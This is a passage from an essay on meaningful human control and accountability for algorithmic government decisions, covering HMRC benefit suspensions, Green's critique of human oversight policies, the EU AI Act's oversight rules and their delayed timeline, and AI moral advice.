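Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask how much control people need over an autonomous system to be responsible for what it does. Governments and campaigners had called for "meaningful human control" of weapons without explaining in detail what that meant. Having a person in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has neither the information nor the options to influence much. Even a person with real influence may misunderstand what the system can do or be unable to respond properly under the circumstances.

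They propose two conditions, both of which a system must meet:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: someone can always trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

*Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study with doctors, quotes the requirement that the person to whom a decision is traced also have "a proper moral understanding".

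HMRC's travel check did badly on tracking because it was meant to stop payments to families who had left the country, but it treated a missed flight as emigration. To meet the tracing condition, HMRC would have to name someone who understood how weak an unused booking was as evidence of emigration and accepted the risk of relying on it. Naming an official who approved each suspension without knowing this would not meet the condition.

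Neither condition requires a person to take part in every decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that highly autonomous systems can and should remain under human control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends mainly on whether a system's behaviour changes along with its controllers' reasons, and less on who operates it. If HMRC decided to make allowances for medical emergencies, a system that tracked HMRC's reasons would begin to make them too. Later work by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, which *An absurdist ethics of AI* summarises, extends control to the whole chain of people and organisations between the developer and the government office. The theory therefore supports careful design and an informed person who takes responsibility for the system more than a human fallback.

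It also leaves the hardest part of a hard decision to someone else. According to the study with doctors, somebody has to establish whose moral reasons are relevant, and which ones, before a system can track them. Officials have good reasons to help both the family about to lose its home and the family with the sick child. A system could track all of these reasons perfectly and still be unable to determine which family to pay.

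### Answering to the people affected

The families may have a claim to a human decision. Matthias describes a responsible person as someone who can explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or who is a proper target for reactions such as resentment and praise. A language model can supply an explanation, but resenting it would achieve nothing. An official can explain herself, take the blame and change her mind after hearing the family.

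Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which people found algorithms' decisions less fair and trustworthy than human decisions, and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. That research dates from 2018, and attitudes may have changed as people have become used to AI. Green also accepts a more durable argument, that treating individuals justly requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. He adds that a general right to a human decision may still be unwise.

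One reply is that the head of the agency can answer for the whole system, which is fairly convincing for ordinary claims. The family with the unused booking wanted someone with the power to restore its payments, and an official who becomes involved only after a complaint can do that. But Green warns that a right to human review after the decision puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. If a system wrongly stops 1,000 payments and one family in five complains, 800 errors remain even if every complaint succeeds. Checking with parents before suspending payments, as HMRC now does, avoids much of this problem.

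In the hardship fund case, the head of the agency can answer only for what she has decided. If she publishes a rule that families about to lose their homes come first, the system can apply it and she can defend it to the parents of the sick child. But if both families are about to lose their homes and the system chooses one, she can tell the other only that the system chose. More rules would help, but Badea and Artus (2021) argue in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application, so some cases will always need further judgement.

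Standing therefore gives an agency a reason to have a person settle each conflict of values, in a policy or in the individual case. It gives much less reason to have an official confirm decisions that the policy has already settled.

### Blame without control

Making an official responsible for a decision can also protect the people above her. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise that people must keep their discretion, and seven demand that human involvement be "meaningful". He finds that most evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect, and that the policies nevertheless make it easier for governments to adopt poor algorithms.

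An agency can easily get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Giving officials real discretion has problems too. In London, police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges have often departed from risk score recommendations, but typically by detaining people whose scores were low enough for release, and they have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green acknowledges an exception, a child welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

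His evidence comes from algorithms that are older and mostly simpler than today's. But the more recent experiments described earlier point to a similar conclusion. In those, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

Green's example of misplaced blame is an arrest in Detroit, where police detained a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. All three companies behind the technology blamed its users, as did the police chief, who said on television that the investigation had failed, not facial recognition. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief and the vendors had chosen to put the system into use, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

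Green, citing earlier work by Elish and by Perrow, compares this with a long-standing pattern in which operators take the blame for failures that more powerful people made likely. The Tempe crash partly fits this pattern, because the operator's employer had removed other safeguards.

However, the person could have done more in some cases than in others. The system gave the operator in Tempe almost no warning, but the detective in Detroit had time to look for other evidence, and Green agrees that the police could have investigated more thoroughly. It is reasonable to blame both a detective who arrests someone on such weak evidence and the chief who gave him the tool. An official who must review 200 claims in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If she misses an error that takes ten minutes to find, most of the blame belongs to whoever set her caseload.

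There are also limits to what an agency can achieve by keeping records. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, recommend that software teams record which agent produced each change to a program, how the team had configured it, and who approved the change. They observe that "the agent decided" doesn't identify anyone who is accountable. But they warn that approving a change is not the same as controlling it. A record that shows only the approver's name would direct the blame to her. A fairer record would also show how long she had to decide, what the system told her, and who decided that one reviewer was enough.

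### Institutional oversight

Green proposes "institutional oversight" as an alternative to banning government algorithms outright or letting them decide alone. It moves the main safeguard from each decision to the time before an agency adopts the system. The agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. It may not use an algorithm that violates rights or is untrustworthy, even with an official supervising. If the plan relies on officials to catch errors, the agency must present evidence that they can. It then publishes the justification, and may use the system only after the public has reviewed and approved it.

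A requirement like this could have made HMRC test its travel data before relying on it. It also places responsibility on the people who choose the system. Public approval could even give a rule for the hardship fund some of the standing of an official's personal choice, because the families could take part in the process that produced it.

The proposal has its own difficulties. Developers replace their models often, so an agency might need new approval several times a year. A majority may also approve a system that harms a small group, such as families who fly from Dublin because they live in Northern Ireland. And the demand for evidence could sometimes lead to worse decisions. Suppose officials alone get 8 per cent of claims wrong, the system alone gets 5 per cent wrong, and officials reviewing the system get 6 per cent wrong. The review adds errors, so on a strict reading it is not effective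 oversight and the agency cannot use it. Since Green also opposes leaving the decision to the algorithm, the agency would have to return to officials alone, who make the most mistakes.

Green's criticism is useful even to an agency that rejects his remedy. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some. The same objection applies to an agency that defends its system by saying that officials always make up their own minds.

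### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Some are part of products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruiting staff or deciding who receives public benefits. A benefits agency in Dublin that used such a system would have to comply.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to:

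- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect when something goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

Article 14 doesn't require a person to make or approve every decision. Its closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for police and border control, so the rule might not prevent an arrest like the one in Detroit.

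The agency that uses a system has duties too. The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that the agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the system helps make decisions about people, the agency must tell them. An official whose employer gave her two minutes per claim could argue that she did not have the necessary support.

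These rules answer part of Green's criticism because they put obligations on developers and agencies as well as on the person overseeing the system, but they don't explicitly require proof that oversight catches errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Making people aware of the bias is also a weak remedy. Green cites studies in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

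The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions that significantly affect them. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge wrong or unfair decisions without explanations. But according to the research programme AlgoSoc, the right covers only systems in the areas listed in Annex III, and applies only when a person has no right to an explanation under other EU law, such as data protection law.

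Most of this is not yet in force. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect that July.

| High-risk system | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for purposes in Annex III, including public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
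| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change to their design |

A system counts as "older" here if the first unit of its type and model was on the market or in use before the rules began to apply. If the agency in Dublin installs a system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, it has until August 2030 to comply.

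Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by then. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postponed the problem. She and Green could both be right, because an oversight rule can be expensive to follow and still fail to protect anyone.

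### Moral advice is not authority

An official who has to choose between the two families might ask an AI system for moral advice. Researchers could test the advice by showing people answers from an AI and from an expert in ethics without telling them which is which. If people preferred the AI's answer 70 per cent of the time, that would be a good reason to let officials consult the AI, since it might raise points they had missed.

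Readers' preference for the AI's answers would not show that its advice was right. Readers may prefer an answer because it is clear, long or agreeable, and in the research on Claude's conversations described earlier, users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could weaken their own judgement. Even excellent advice would not give the AI the right to decide. The people who rated the answers were not the two families, and neither family agreed to let the raters' favourite adviser decide. A patient may think her sister gives better medical advice than her doctor, but this doesn't allow the sister to consent to an operation for her.

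An agency could design the adviser to reduce the risk that the official simply follows it. One kind of adviser would take principles the agency has already adopted and work out what they imply for the two families. People would still choose the principles, but the official may come to treat the result as the answer. Another kind would give no recommendation and would instead ask her questions, such as whether she would choose differently if the sick child were older. This would leave more of the reasoning to her but take more of her time. The questions would still influence her by directing her attention to some considerations and away from others.

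Advice may also weaken people's moral skill. Cheong and colleagues reviewed 33 philosophical papers on the ethics of AI agents and drew attention to "ethical fading", in which people fail to see the moral side of a situation. A coding agent that adds a feature also decides how long to keep users' data and whether blind people can use the new screen. These choices look technical, and if a developer approves the whole change, perhaps nobody has made them deliberately. The same could happen in a benefits agency if a system ranked applications by date and officials stopped noticing that this favours families who know how to apply quickly.

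In one of the papers in the review, Han accepts that AI might give more accurate advice about what to do, but doubts that it can do much to develop students' practical wisdom, because it lacks emotional and behavioural capacities. Accurate AI advice could therefore improve decisions now while leaving fewer people able to judge whether later advice is good.

Cheong and colleagues suggest that teams name the kinds of choice an agent must never make alone, and have the agent list every choice its instructions did not settle. For the hardship fund, this list would show an official where she has to use her own judgement. But nobody has tested these suggestions with software teams, and they come from philosophical arguments, some about companion or negotiation chatbots. Cheong and colleagues also leave open whether long use of coding agents makes developers worse at recognising ethical issues.

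A benefits agency could test this by randomly assigning its officials to an adviser that recommends, an adviser that only asks questions, or no adviser. After a year, they would all review the same unfamiliar applications without help, each containing a moral problem that nobody had pointed out. If officials without an adviser noticed 60 per cent of the problems, the agency would need about 390 reviews in each group to detect a fall to 50 per cent, and more if each official reviewed several applications. The test would measure whether officials notice a conflict of values, which they must do before they can take responsibility for settling it.
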